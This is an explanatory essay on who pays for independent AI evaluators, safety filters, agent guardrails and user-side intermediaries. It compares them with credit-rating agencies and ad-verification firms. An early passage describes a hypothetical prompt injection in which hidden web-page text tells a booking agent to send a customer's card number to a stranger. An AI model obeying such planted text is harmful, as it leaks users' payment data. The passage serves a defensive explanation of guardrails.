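# Who pays for independent layers between AI developers and users

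## What the layers do and why payment is hard

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models, and most people use them through a chat service, a work tool or an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The developers test their models and build in safeguards. But they have a commercial interest in the test results, so other organisations have begun to do some of the checking. An independent layer is a product or organisation that sits between an AI developer and its users, is not owned by the developer, and checks the models, filters what passes between them and users, or represents users.

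Somebody has to pay for each of these layers, and who pays affects what the layer looks for and publishes. Credit-rating agencies, antivirus companies and firms that verify online advertising faced the same problem earlier, and their records are long enough to learn from.

### Four layers and one request

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or a developer's safety practices and reports what it finds. One example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents.

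A safety filter is software that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. One free example is gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the operator supplies a written policy and a message, and the software returns a classification of the message and the reasoning behind it.

An agent guardrail checks or limits an agent's actions, such as tool calls, payments and data transfers. The start-up Rein Security sells guardrail software to businesses.

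A user-side intermediary is a service the user chooses to filter, negotiate or act on their behalf with platforms and AI systems. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, is a modest example. It forwards a person's questions to models from several developers and withholds the person's IP address. Social media middleware is similar. It is third-party software that changes what a platform shows its users.

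Suppose a man asks an AI agent on a travel site to book a flight to Lisbon for under $400. His user-side intermediary receives the request first and removes his home address, which the booking does not need. The travel site's safety filter then checks the wording before the request reaches the model. The model searches for fares, and one of the pages it opens contains hidden text instructing agents to send the customer's card number to a stranger. If the trick works, the model proposes sending the number.

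The agent guardrail sits at this point, between the model and its tools. The software company Splunk sells one that compares each proposed action with the buyer's policy, allows or blocks the action before it runs, and logs the decision. The travel site has to add such a check itself because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in point for applying a policy before a call runs. Microsoft noted this gap when it introduced a toolkit to fill it. Once the real payment has gone through, the model writes a confirmation, the safety filter checks it, and the intermediary passes it to the customer.

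The evaluator did its work weeks before the booking, perhaps by measuring how often hidden text fools the model. That work affected the booking only if the developer fixed the flaw or the travel site chose a model with a better result. An evaluator pays for testing once per model version, however many people use the model, whereas a filter uses computing power on every message it checks, which can be expensive. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some of its own launches.

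### Three tests of independence

A layer may depend on the companies it checks because they own it, supply its revenue, or can cut off its access to the model, the data or the users.

Ownership is the easiest to look up, but it can change in a day. Rein Security has raised $35 million, with its latest round led by two venture funds, Glilot Capital and Sienna Venture Capital, according to Nordqvist's *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents* (2026). Venture funds expect to sell their stakes one day. The software company Anaconda bought another guardrail vendor, Enkrypt AI, in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, so customers who chose an outside product now have one owned by an AI developer.

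The revenue test has to cover whoever could stop paying later, as well as whoever pays now. For example, Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million to cover six years, and it holds the contracts with the Board's members. Meta cannot take that money back, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Board relies wholly on Meta to refill the trust. The Board's independence therefore weakens as the next payment approaches.

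*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluators' access to resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at its own discretion. It counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the funded period, but free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's own. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, Sunbird AI in Uganda rented its processors with a foundation's grant and reached high independence. Lelapa AI in South Africa also controlled its own tests, but it ran them on free Microsoft credits and reached only partial independence. No project that controlled only the design of its tests reached more than partial independence. The paper concedes that its definitions account for some of this pattern, because they include the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

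METR is hard to place on these tests. It passes on ownership because no developer owns it. It passes on revenue if only cash counts, since it is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and bars gifts from employees of the leading developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from those developers (tokens are the units in which they measure and bill model use). It fails on access because it needs the developers' consent to examine anything they have not released. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access as an example.

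*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that evaluators who want to see the next model may feel pressure to go easy on the current one. Developers don't have to make a threat for this to happen. People would notice if a developer shut out a well-known evaluator after a bad report, which probably gives METR some protection that a smaller group lacks.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, the free filter, so it fails on ownership and is not strictly an independent layer. It brings in no revenue. OpenAI paid for development, and the business that runs the filter pays only for the computing. It does better than METR on access, because OpenAI cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) attaches a usage policy to the release, but the licence lets anyone modify and deploy the software.

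Another company could download the filter, write its own policy and sell the result as a service. That company might pass all three tests while relying on a part that a developer made. OpenAI would still have shaped what the filter detects and would decide whether to release a better version. It also influences the rules, since OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies for the filter. Microsoft's guardrail toolkit is similarly an open-source product from a company that also builds models.

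### Why those who benefit do not buy

The buyer of protection is often not the person it protects. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, illustrates this with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud, because the loss fell on the party that could prevent it. The travel site buys the guardrail, but the customer is the one harmed if his card number leaks. If the site owes him nothing, it has little reason to pay for a good guardrail, just as the British, Norwegian and Dutch banks had little reason to prevent fraud.

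Free riding means benefiting from a service that others paid for. Published safety findings are especially open to it because one reader's use does not diminish them for others, and nobody can withhold them from people who did not pay. A guardrail protects only the systems it runs on, so a company that does not buy one does not get its protection. This difference is probably a large part of why venture funds back guardrail companies while evaluators seek money from donors.

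Some harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor users, a side effect economists call an externality. Anderson took his example from the economist Hal Varian, who described attackers taking over thousands of home computers and using them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect himself, but would hardly spend $1 to keep attackers from using his machine to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore later compared insecure machines to air pollution. If an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the harm falls on patients who may never have used the model, and no customer's payment reflects their interest.

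Even a buyer who wants protection for himself has trouble telling good protection from bad. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how this kind of problem can prevent trade in used cars, when owners know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. In his model, car quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with quality above 0.75 stop selling too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers would also refuse to pay more than 2, so no car is sold at any price.

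Anderson applied the argument to security products, whose makers know far more about their quality than customers do. The problem seems severe for safety filters, because a company that has seen no harm cannot easily tell whether its filter stopped an attack or no attack came.

Better information helps users up to a point. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues put people in a simulated market where they could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from one round to the next. An accuracy score for each system, though an incomplete guide to its quality, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. With full information, participants avoided the bad systems but delegated only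 about 58 percent of predictions to systems that were right nine times in ten.

The experiment tested choices between AI systems, and choosing between the layers that check them may well be harder. Still, it suggests that a single truthful number is worth a good deal to buyers. Somebody has to pay to produce that number, and buyers must then judge the people who produce it. Anderson and Moore warned that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that "approved" products are less secure than random ones.

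### A $2 million evaluation

Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and tells a million users which tasks they can safely leave to a model. If that information is worth $5 to each user, the total benefit is $5 million, so the evaluation is worth doing. But no user will buy it, because they would be spending $2 million to gain $5.

The users could pool their money. If the price is $2 each, all one million must pay, and a single refusal makes the plan fail. If it is $4 each, only half must pay, and each user would rather be in the half that reads the report for free. With so many users, one person's contribution will almost never determine whether the plan succeeds, so each has good reason not to contribute.

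An entrepreneur might instead pay for the evaluation and sell the report at $5 a copy, which would take 400,000 buyers to break even. But the useful part fits in a sentence, such as "hidden-text attacks on this model succeed one time in twenty". Once the first buyer or a journalist repeats it, nobody else has a reason to pay, even though the finding is as useful as before. If the finding stays secret and 400,000 people buy the report while 600,000 do not, the entrepreneur breaks even, but the non-buyers miss out on $3 million of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to deliver.

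Now suppose the same flaw exposes ten million non-users to fraud, and the evaluation is worth $1 to each of them. Its total value rises to $15 million, but users would pay no more than before. If a more thorough version cost $8 million, users would turn it down even if they could act together.

A developer might pay for an evaluation because a good result helps sell its model. Suppose a published pass would bring it $3 million in profit and a published failure would cost it $3 million. It will spend $2 million on the evaluation only if it puts the chance of a pass above five in six. If the contract lets it withhold a failure, the threshold falls to two in three. The second contract produces more evaluations, but the public sees only the passes, and under both contracts the developers with the most doubtful models don't commission one. Readers ought to treat a missing result as a bad sign,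 which would push every developer with a decent result to publish. Erlei and colleagues note from earlier research that this pressure often falls short, because sellers disclose selectively and withhold what is unfavourable. A developer can also improve its odds by hiring a lenient evaluator, which may be cheaper than fixing the model.

An insurer that covers businesses against the model's mistakes might expect $40 million in claims. If the evaluation helps it avoid a tenth of that, by turning away the riskiest customers or demanding repairs, it saves $4 million, and the evaluation is worth the price. The insurer would rather not publish the results, since rivals would use them for free, and it has no reason to look for harms that its policies exclude.

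An advertiser that spends $100 million a year on placements beside the model's answers would pay $2 million to avoid wasting 3 percent of that money on ads next to offensive or fake material. It cares about what appears near its ads and may never ask whether the answers are safe to follow.

A state can tax each user $2, publish the report and leave every user $3 better off, because nobody can opt out of the tax. It can also consider the ten million non-users, whom the other payers have little reason to count. But the evaluation then depends on a public budget and on whichever government is in power. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that supervises evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

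Evaluators of the leading models get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. They name insurers, business users, industry levies and funds controlled by a regulator as alternatives, but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The distortions described below are those we would expect from each payer's interests.

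| Payer | Reason to pay | Distortion to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Protection for themselves | Too little evaluation, because of free riding; poor products survive because users cannot judge them |
| The developer under evaluation | A good result sells the model | Shopping for a lenient evaluator; failures stay unpublished |
| A developer that gives a layer away | Wider use of its models; goodwill | The developer's priorities and blind spots carry over; paid rivals lose sales |
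| Business customers | Fewer losses; legal cover | The product protects the business before its customers; managers pick a big name to avoid blame, a habit Anderson described |
| Insurers | Fewer and more predictable claims | Neglect of uninsured harms; Anderson's example is medical payment systems that served insurers at the cost of patients' privacy |
| Advertisers | Less waste and embarrassment | Checks cover what appears near advertisements and little else |
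| Donors | Belief in the cause | Donors' interests set the agenda; work stops when the grant ends |
| The state, from taxes | Public safety | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Developers jointly, through a compulsory pooled fee | Legal duty | Lobbying over the size of the fee and over who assigns the evaluators |

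## Payment by the party being judged: credit ratings

An AI developer that pays for its own evaluation is in much the same position as a company that borrows money by selling bonds. The company, known as the issuer, pays an agency such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch to grade the risk that it will fail to repay, and investors read the grade for free. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. The agencies used to charge investors instead, and a few smaller ones still do, so researchers have been able to compare the two arrangements.

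### From selling manuals to charging issuers

John Moody started the business of selling ratings to investors in 1909, according to a history of the industry from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. The business had the same weakness as the $5 evaluation report described earlier, since one subscriber could pass the ratings on to everyone else. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) points out that the agencies depended on enforcing contracts against sharing, and that they changed their model in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

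Copying explains why the agencies wanted a new payer, but not why issuers agreed to pay. One likely reason is that regulators used ratings to restrict which bonds some financial institutions could hold, so an issuer without a rating lost a large group of buyers. The bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 may also have made issuers more eager to prove they were financially sound. The question-and-answer guide *How do the rating agencies earn their living?* lists these explanations without settling on one.

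The fee is small compared with what a good rating can be worth. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed for most deals, with a minimum of $67,500. At that rate, a company borrowing $500 million would pay at most $212,500. If a better rating cut its interest rate by ten basis points, it would save $500,000 a year.

The agencies' fastest growth came from structured securities. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice could earn the highest rating, AAA, even when many of the mortgages were risky. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Then homeowners defaulted in large numbers, and the agencies had to downgrade many of these securities.

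Some analysts at the rating agencies had expected trouble. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) quotes messages published in 2008 by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Another hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The SEC also found that the agencies had adjusted the results of their risk models without recording why. The economists Griffin and Tang later found that such adjustments tended to raise the rating.

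### When a false rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the argument that having issuers pay for ratings corrupts them. The argument rests on several premises. The issuer picks the agency, and pays only if it likes the rating enough to publish it. A higher rating lets the issuer sell its securities for more. Some investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on how the investment turns out. An agency that publishes a false rating suffers only if the investment later defaults, which may take years or never happen.

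Payment by the issuer gives a rating agency a reason to inflate ratings only if the fee depends on what the agency concludes, since it would otherwise gain nothing by favoring the issuer. Some investors must also fail to recognize inflated ratings, or no issuer would pay for one.

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency's research identifies the type correctly with probability *e*, which is between 1/2 and 1. The agency posts a fee *f*, does its research and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns *f* only by proposing a good one.

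Suppose the research says "bad" and the agency reports "good" anyway. Investors can discover the lie only after a default, and then they ignore the agency's ratings from that point on, which costs it future profits worth *R*. Since the research is right with probability *e*, the chance of a default that exposes the agency is *e* × *p*. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

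Suppose the fee is $1 million, the agency's research is right nine times in ten, a bad investment defaults one time in five, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. The expected loss from lying is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. If house prices boom and bad investments default only one time in twenty, the expected loss falls to $450,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency lies, even though the fee and the value of its reputation haven't changed. This fits a finding by other researchers, cited by Bolton and colleagues, that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

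A large client gives an agency even more reason to inflate a rating. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers (the banks that put the deals together) brought in 80 percent of the business. If an arranger would respond to one bad rating by taking four later deals elsewhere, the agency loses $5 million in fees by being honest, well above the $1.8 million it risks by lying.

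The agency also sets its own fee, and it can charge more when more investors are trusting, because a good rating then sells more of the investment at a high price. So a boom may change both sides of the inequality, because more trust raises *f* and fewer defaults lower the expected penalty.

### Shopping among honest agencies

Published ratings can be too high even if no agency lies. In a 2009 model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, every agency truthfully reports what it finds, but the issuer chooses which rating to publish, and that choice is enough to bias published ratings upward.

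Suppose a security deserves a score of 60 out of 100, and each agency's honest estimate is independently ten points too high or ten points too low, with equal chances. An issuer that asks one agency will get 60 on average. An issuer that asks two and publishes the higher score will get 70 three times in four and 50 otherwise, for an average of 65. With three agencies, the average is 67.5.

The bias grows with the size of the errors. If each estimate were off by only two points, asking three agencies would raise the average published score to just 61.5. Skreta and Veldkamp likewise found that more complex securities lead to more ratings shopping and more bias. Pools of mortgages were much harder to assess than ordinary company debt.

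An investor who knew that three agencies had looked at the security could subtract 7.5 points and be right on average, but the rejected opinions stay private. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, said in 2008 that the market does not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

Adding agencies can therefore make things worse. A second rating could give investors more information, but a second agency also gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues found that over a broad range of conditions the harm from shopping outweighs the benefit of the extra information, and investors and issuers together do better with a single agency.

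In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still pay several agencies and publish only the ratings it likes. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require publication of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to invest in accuracy, so a regulator may need to oversee its methods. A proposal under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 would have gone further by taking the choice of agency away from the issuers of structured securities.

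Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds cannot easily shop for a better rating, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can rate these bonds without the issuer's help because companies publish their accounts. But the issuer of a structured security could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data on the underlying loans.

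### What happened when the payer or the competition changed

S&P's late switch to issuer fees, in July 1974, gave researchers a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and the gap disappeared after S&P began charging issuers.

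S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly ten basis points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in company finances cannot explain the change.

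Still, a higher rating may be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches, comparing issuer-paid with investor-paid agencies before and after. Companies that the issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically went on to earn higher profits. These agencies also became better and faster at predicting default, relative to the investor-paid ones. The paper's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency information the public does not have. Becker and Milbourn confirm that agencies consider such private information only when the issuer pays.

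The two studies are partly compatible, since an agency could learn more from its paying clients and also give them the benefit of the doubt. Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to better information, although large issuers may also have had more information to share.

Becker and Milbourn studied how S&P and Moody's responded when they had to compete harder with Fitch for issuers' fees. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the two older agencies' ratings of companies rose by 0.19 of a step on average, equivalent to one company in five moving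 up a step, for instance from A− to A. After the researchers controlled for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the increase was equivalent to about one company in nine moving up a step. For individual bonds, it was equivalent to only one in 17.

The ratings also became less informative. Companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment-grade" rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This change is larger than the modest rise in rating levels would suggest, and it matters more to lenders.

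The claim that Fitch's growth caused the change in ratings is less secure than the correlation between them, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share alone, which events late in the period could not have affected. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result with the same objection in mind.

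Competition from a rating agency paid by investors seems to improve the ratings that issuers pay for. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, Xia (2014) looked at companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover them. The study used about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and compared S&P's ratings with a separate statistical estimate of each company's default risk. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in that risk, according to a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. S&P's downgrades also moved markets more.

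S&P's ratings improved only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating. This may be because a lower public rating from an agency not paid by issuers made S&P's leniency visible before any default. That explanation is more plausible than S&P simply learning from a competitor's research, since it should then have learned from the higher ratings too.

### The case for issuer fees

Defenders of issuer-pays mostly argue that agencies need to protect their reputations. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) uses a formal model to argue that agencies give sound ratings because their future business depends on being believed. Some evidence from ordinary bonds supports this. In a 2003 study of changes in Moody's and S&P ratings, Covitz and Harrison found that reputation outweighed any conflict of interest.

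Elamin argues that this protection failed in structured securities because investors could not check the ratings. Outside analysts could use a company's accounts to judge its bonds, but the prospectus for a mortgage security often gave little information about the loans. In his model, an agency will not keep reporting honestly if nobody can ever verify its ratings, however much it cares about the future. If verification is possible, the agency will stay honest only if it cares enough about the future and the chance of exposure is high enough.

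A simplified calculation shows why a rating agency must both value its future profits and face some chance of exposure to have a reason to be honest. Suppose an honest agency makes $1 million a year, a false rating brings in an extra $1 million once, and exposure ends the business. An agency that values next year's dollar at 90 cents puts its future profits at $9 million, so an 11 percent chance of exposure is about enough to keep it honest. If its managers expect to leave soon and value next year's dollar at 40 cents, its future profits are worth only $670,000 to them, and even certain exposure would not deter them. With no chance of exposure, neither agency has a reason to be honest.

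The penalty may also be smaller than the theory assumes. Moody's income from rating structured securities fell steeply after the crisis, but its income from other ratings dipped only slightly and soon grew again. Customers apparently did not hold its failures in rating mortgage securities against its ratings of companies.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends issuer-pays, notes that even in the crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings, so the agencies had the order roughly right. But bank capital requirements and pension fund investment rules depend on the level of the rating, and an investor who buys a security as AAA can still suffer heavy losses if it is only the best of a bad group.

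There is also evidence that fees were not the whole problem. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examines S&P's ratings of subprime securities from July 2007 to June 2009, when the market for new deals had collapsed and the agency had no new-issue fees to win. The ratings stayed inflated. An agency may be slow to downgrade because doing so would mean admitting its earlier mistake, and changing who pays would not fix that.

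Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest. An investor who owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and one betting against it wants a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three occasions on which someone passed clients' positions to the founder of Egan-Jones. In an accompanying experiment, participants who played the rater leaned towards the client's position, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

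Free riding also persists. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. In the model, the investor-paid agency produced more accurate ratings but could not take over the market, partly because other investors benefited from its work without paying. Society was worse off on balance because two agencies were researching the same bonds.

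Investor-paid ratings aren't reliably better in practice either. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones did revise its ratings more often, with fewer sudden drops of several steps. An agency's quality seems to matter at least as much as who pays it, and the main benefit of an investor-paid agency may be its effect on the other agencies.

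### Which premises hold for AI evaluation

Evaluators that specialise in the most advanced AI models depend on a few clients even more than rating agencies do. Such an evaluator has only a handful of developers to work with, fewer than the 12 arrangers that dominated the subprime sample. If it refuses to please one of them, it could lose a large share of its income and its access to that developer's future models. For an evaluator that takes no fees, access alone can serve as *f*.

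A favourable AI evaluation is worth less to a developer than a good credit rating is to a bond issuer, at least for now. The issuer can calculate how much interest a better rating saves, and many investors may not buy without one. A favourable evaluation gives the developer some good publicity and helps reassure customers. It would be worth more if a law or an insurer made passing a condition of doing business, but evaluators would then face more pressure to give a passing result.

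The largest difference is that AI evaluators have no default record to be judged against. Becker and Milbourn could score thousands of ratings by checking which companies had defaulted three years later. If an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon and no attack follows, the evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried. By the time anyone finds out, the developer has probably replaced the model. Even an evaluator with a reputation worth $100 million would therefore risk little by misjudging a model. If a wrong judgement had a 0.5 percent chance of coming to light, the expected loss would be $500,000, less than a $1 million fee.

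This applies less to claims that others can test. If an evaluator reports that hidden-text attacks on a released model succeed 5% of the time, and outside researchers find a rate of 25%, the evaluator's reputation could suffer within weeks. Claims about unreleased models, or about how a developer monitors its own staff and systems, are harder for outsiders to test and so closer to the mortgage ratings. Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for the parts of an evaluator's report that others can test, but a poor one for the rest.

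Developers can shop for favorable evaluations, as issuers shop for ratings, wherever they decide which results to publish. Evaluators use different tests and can honestly disagree, so their errors are probably large, and the arithmetic for three honest agencies also applies to three honest evaluators. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would help for the same reason as with ratings.

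The defence based on private information also applies to AI, and it may be the best argument for working closely with developers. But an evaluator can get that information without charging a fee, as METR does when it sees unreleased models without taking the developers' cash. That removes the conflict of interest over fees, though METR still depends on developers for access.

Access also limits how far AI evaluation could copy the most encouraging result from credit ratings, the effect of Egan-Jones on S&P. Much as S&P can rate a company that refuses to pay, an evaluator with no developer as a client can test any released model through the same paid service that customers use, and could embarrass a more lenient evaluator that had tested the same thing. But Egan-Jones could work from the accounts that companies must publish, while outsiders have nothing comparable for an unreleased model.

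## Verification paid for by advertisers and platforms

Online advertising seems to avoid the main problem with the issuer-pays model, because the buyer pays the checker. An advertiser hires a firm such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science (IAS) to check that its ads reach real people and appear beside acceptable content. The website that sells the ad space does not choose the firm.

This differs from a platform paying outsiders to check what its users post, though people often confuse the two. Meta, for example, paid fact-checking organisations to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. The fact-checkers worked for Meta and judged whether posts were true, regardless of the ads beside them.

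### How a firm checks an ad

When someone opens a news page, software auctions the ad space while the page loads. DoubleVerify sells checks that run before and after that sale, as Tushnet (2026) explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, an account of a court ruling. Its pre-bid service tries to stop the advertiser from bidding when the visitor is a bot. After an ad has run, its post-serve service removes views by ordinary bots from the number the advertiser pays for, and reports malicious bots so the advertiser can ask for a refund. Verification firms also measure whether the ad was visible and what content surrounded it.

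Verification firms charge mainly by volume, usually a few cents per thousand ads. Suppose an advertiser buys a billion ads at $5 per thousand and has them checked at seven cents per thousand. The ads cost $5 million and the checking costs $70,000. If 4 percent of the ads went to bots, the advertiser wasted $200,000, so the checking pays for itself if it recovers a little over a third of that.

To check an ad, a verification firm needs to run its code where the ad appears. On an ordinary website, the code can travel inside the ad, or the publisher can install it on the page. A closed platform such as a social network can refuse outside code and supply its own data. The firm then needs access from the company it is checking, even though the advertiser pays the bill.

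Some of the money comes from publishers, who sell the ad space. IAS earned $15.7 million from them in the first quarter of 2024, according to *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a March 2025 report by Adalytics, which analyses ad data for advertisers.

The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US nonprofit, sets standards for ad verification and accredits services that meet them. Its standards separate "general" invalid traffic, which routine checks against lists can catch, from "sophisticated" invalid traffic, such as bots that pose as people. DoubleVerify and IAS are both accredited to detect the sophisticated kind, and DoubleVerify is also accredited for pre-bid detection. Accounting firms such as Ernst & Young carry out the annual audits. A verification company seeking accreditation pays for its own audit, which Adalytics says costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Accreditation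 covers a firm's methods in general, so an advertiser cannot learn from it how many bots saw its ads last month.

### Why a paying buyer may want good news

A marketing manager or an advertising agency usually orders the check, and both are spending someone else's money. Suppose a manager spends $100,000 on 20 million ads, or $5 per thousand. If an honest check shows that a tenth of the viewers were bots, the manager paid $5.56 per thousand to reach people, unless the company gets a refund. The manager's results look worse, and so does the agency that picked the websites. A report that finds only 1 percent wouldn't embarrass either of them.

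The verification firm has a similar reason to avoid alarming its client. If it reports that 4 percent of the billion ads went to bots, and the client moves a quarter of its budget to television, the firm loses $17,500 of its $70,000 fee. Fear of bots helps sell bot filters, which gives the firm a reason to publicise bots in general but not to look for the ones its own filter missed.

Even a client that wants the truth may be unable to check it, because some advertisers never receive the detailed logs that show who or what loaded each ad.

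### The Adalytics report

Adalytics tested the filters with visitors it knew to be bots. Some bots save a record of everything a page loads, including the ads and the code that comes with them. Adalytics gathered such records from three sources, covering more than two million websites and over seven years:

- HTTP Archive, a research project, visits websites from Google's data centres and openly declares itself a bot. Its identifying text has been on the advertising industry's list of known bots since 2013.
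- URLScan.io, a security service, scans suspicious pages and sometimes presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- An unnamed company visits about seven million websites a month, also posing as a human visitor.

Every visitor was a bot, so any "human" label was a mistake. A tool that IAS supplies to publishers labelled HTTP Archive's bot as human 16 percent of the time (the report's summary gives 17 percent). It labelled URLScan's bot as human 77 percent of the time, in a sample of more than 1,200 websites. On the Washington Post's site, the tool labelled the self-declared bot as human in 22 of 32 monthly visits. During a single visit to a Swiss news site, it returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

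Error rates like these matter more where bots are common. Arena Group, a publisher that blocks self-declared bots, told Adalytics that bots and data centres account for 25 to 30 percent of its page visits. If bots make 25 percent of visits, and a tool misses 16 percent of them but never mistakes a person for a bot, about 5 percent of the visits it classifies as human are by bots. If it misses 77 percent, the share is about 20 percent.

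Even correctly identified bots sometimes received ads. In one case, the IAS tool identified URLScan's bot on a Tripadvisor page, but the bot still received an ad for Air New Zealand. A label in the ad's code suggested that the airline was paying IAS to help it avoid suspicious traffic. US Navy ads shown to bots carried a similar label for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance.

The report did not estimate what share of all ads went to bots, and it cautioned against assigning blame, since several companies handle each ad and any of them can ignore a correct warning. DoubleVerify's claim that its pre-bid service filters out 99 percent of general invalid traffic could therefore still be true. If bots trigger a billion auctions, a filter that good still lets ten million through, so a long report could contain many examples without disproving the claim.

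DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* called the findings "inaccurate and misleading". DoubleVerify argued that a bot that gets past the pre-bid filter can still be caught after the ad runs and before the client pays. It also accused Adalytics of picking evidence that suited its case, according to the trade magazine Campaign Asia. MediaPost reported that the MRC's analysis found Adalytics had misunderstood the industry's standard practice of filtering bots after ads run. The MRC knows these systems well, but it had also accredited the firms Adalytics criticized.

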